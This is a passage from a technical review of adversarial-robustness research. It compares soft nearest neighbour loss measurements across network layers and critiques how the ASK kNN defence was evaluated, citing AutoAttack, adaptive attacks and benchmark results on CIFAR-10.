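Frosst and colleagues also asked whether mixing conflicts with robustness. They used 128 MNIST test digits to measure the soft nearest neighbour loss in two networks, one trained on attacked images and the other on clean images.

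| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolutional | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected | 1.75 | 0.46 |
| Output scores | 0.13 | 0.21 |

They took the higher values in the convolutional layers as support for mixing. But they fixed the temperature at 100 for these measurements, so the loss also depends on the scale of the features. If training halves every distance in a layer, each digit keeps the same nearest neighbours, but the weights become more equal and the loss moves towards about 2.4, its value when all 128 digits count equally.

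Scale may also affect the ordinary network's loss, which is higher in the fully connected layer than in the convolutional layer before it, even though later layers usually separate the classes better. Larger distances could also explain part of the fall from 1.75 to 0.46 after adversarial training. Measuring each layer at its own best temperature would remove the effect of scale.

### How far the two findings conflict

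There is little conflict in early layers. Frosst and colleagues found that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 leaves the classes mixed in most of a ResNet's blocks and separates them in the last one. Wang and colleagues apply their loss to a late block. If the MNIST measurements are right, adversarial training also mixes the classes in early layers and separates them in a later one.

Frosst and colleagues raise the loss in late hidden layers, while Wang and colleagues lower it. These choices conflict even though one group used clean images and the other used attacked ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so with the same reference points and temperature, the loss under the worst perturbation is at least as high as the loss on the clean image. A layer therefore cannot have a low worst-case loss and a high clean loss.

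Wang and colleagues want an attacked image to stay among examples of its true class, so that the vote is still right. Frosst and colleagues instead want it to land where few neighbours support the predicted class, so that its low credibility reveals the attack. They "do not claim robustness to adversarial examples", so their results don't contradict a gain in robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' results, in turn, don't show whether separating the classes makes credibility worse.

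Wang and colleagues trained a network with the soft nearest neighbour loss, but they do not state whether they raised or lowered it, so their results do not provide a direct comparison. They probably lowered it, because DkNN's accuracy on block 4 rose by 5 points, and raising the loss would mix the classes there, which should make the vote less accurate. A clearer experiment would train the same network with the loss raised and with it lowered in each layer, then measure both accuracy and credibility under attacks on the neighbours.

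### A stronger test

The most effective attacks in Wang and colleagues' evaluation use losses that the ASK-trained network was already trained against. PGD maximises the cross-entropy and the ASK attack maximises the ASK loss. The adversarially trained baseline was trained only against the cross-entropy, so some of the ASK-trained network's advantage under the ASK attack may be specific to the ASK loss. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the defence's accuracy on block 4 only from 43.6% to 42.87%, so the attack had nearly converged. However, more steps on the same loss may never find errors that a different loss would.

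Athalye and colleagues recommend testing a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. They also suggest running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image. Two attacks that each succeed on 40% of images could together succeed on up to 80%, so reporting accuracy separately for each attack can greatly understate a classifier's vulnerability.

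Past results justify this caution. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The ASK defence includes adversarial training, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes as still robust in practice. A complete collapse is therefore unlikely, but the extra points ASK adds over adversarial training alone are in doubt.

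For the network's own output, the standard test is AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts:

- an untargeted version of PGD on the cross-entropy, with automatic step sizes
- a targeted version on a different loss
- a targeted search for small perturbations
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports accuracy under AutoAttack, under 20 and 100 steps of PGD, and under the worst of several attacks for each image.

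*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects AutoAttack results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best network reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. The ASK defence's 40.36% is below that average even though it was measured under plain PGD, a weaker attack, but many of the listed networks are much larger than VGG16. Bunzel also argues that robustness papers should report how much clean accuracy a defence loses relative to an ordinary network. The average drop for these networks is 7.6 points when they are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

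AutoAttack is not enough to test the kNN vote, because three of its four attacks need gradients. Even when gradients are available, its standard objective can be wrong. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences with spare output classes that absorb attacked images. AutoAttack's objective treats a move into a spare class as a success even though this doesn't defeat the defence, so AutoAttack overestimates the defence's robustness.

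An attack tailored to the ASK defence could maximise the log-odds, whose gradient does not fade, and target each wrong class in turn. It could refresh the reference points as the image moves, as the 2020 hinge attack does, and also try a soft vote with a moving threshold. Some runs could start from images that already fool the network's output, and others from wrong-class images. Square Attack could work directly on the vote shares. An image would count as robust only if the real vote stayed correct throughout every attack.

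A fair comparison of attacks also requires equal computation and reliable code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks with the same limit on forward and backward passes, and scored each by how close it came to the best known result across all perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, the automatic version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A weak result for an older attack can therefore reflect its settings or code. This is a particular concern with the radius attack because of its shortened run.
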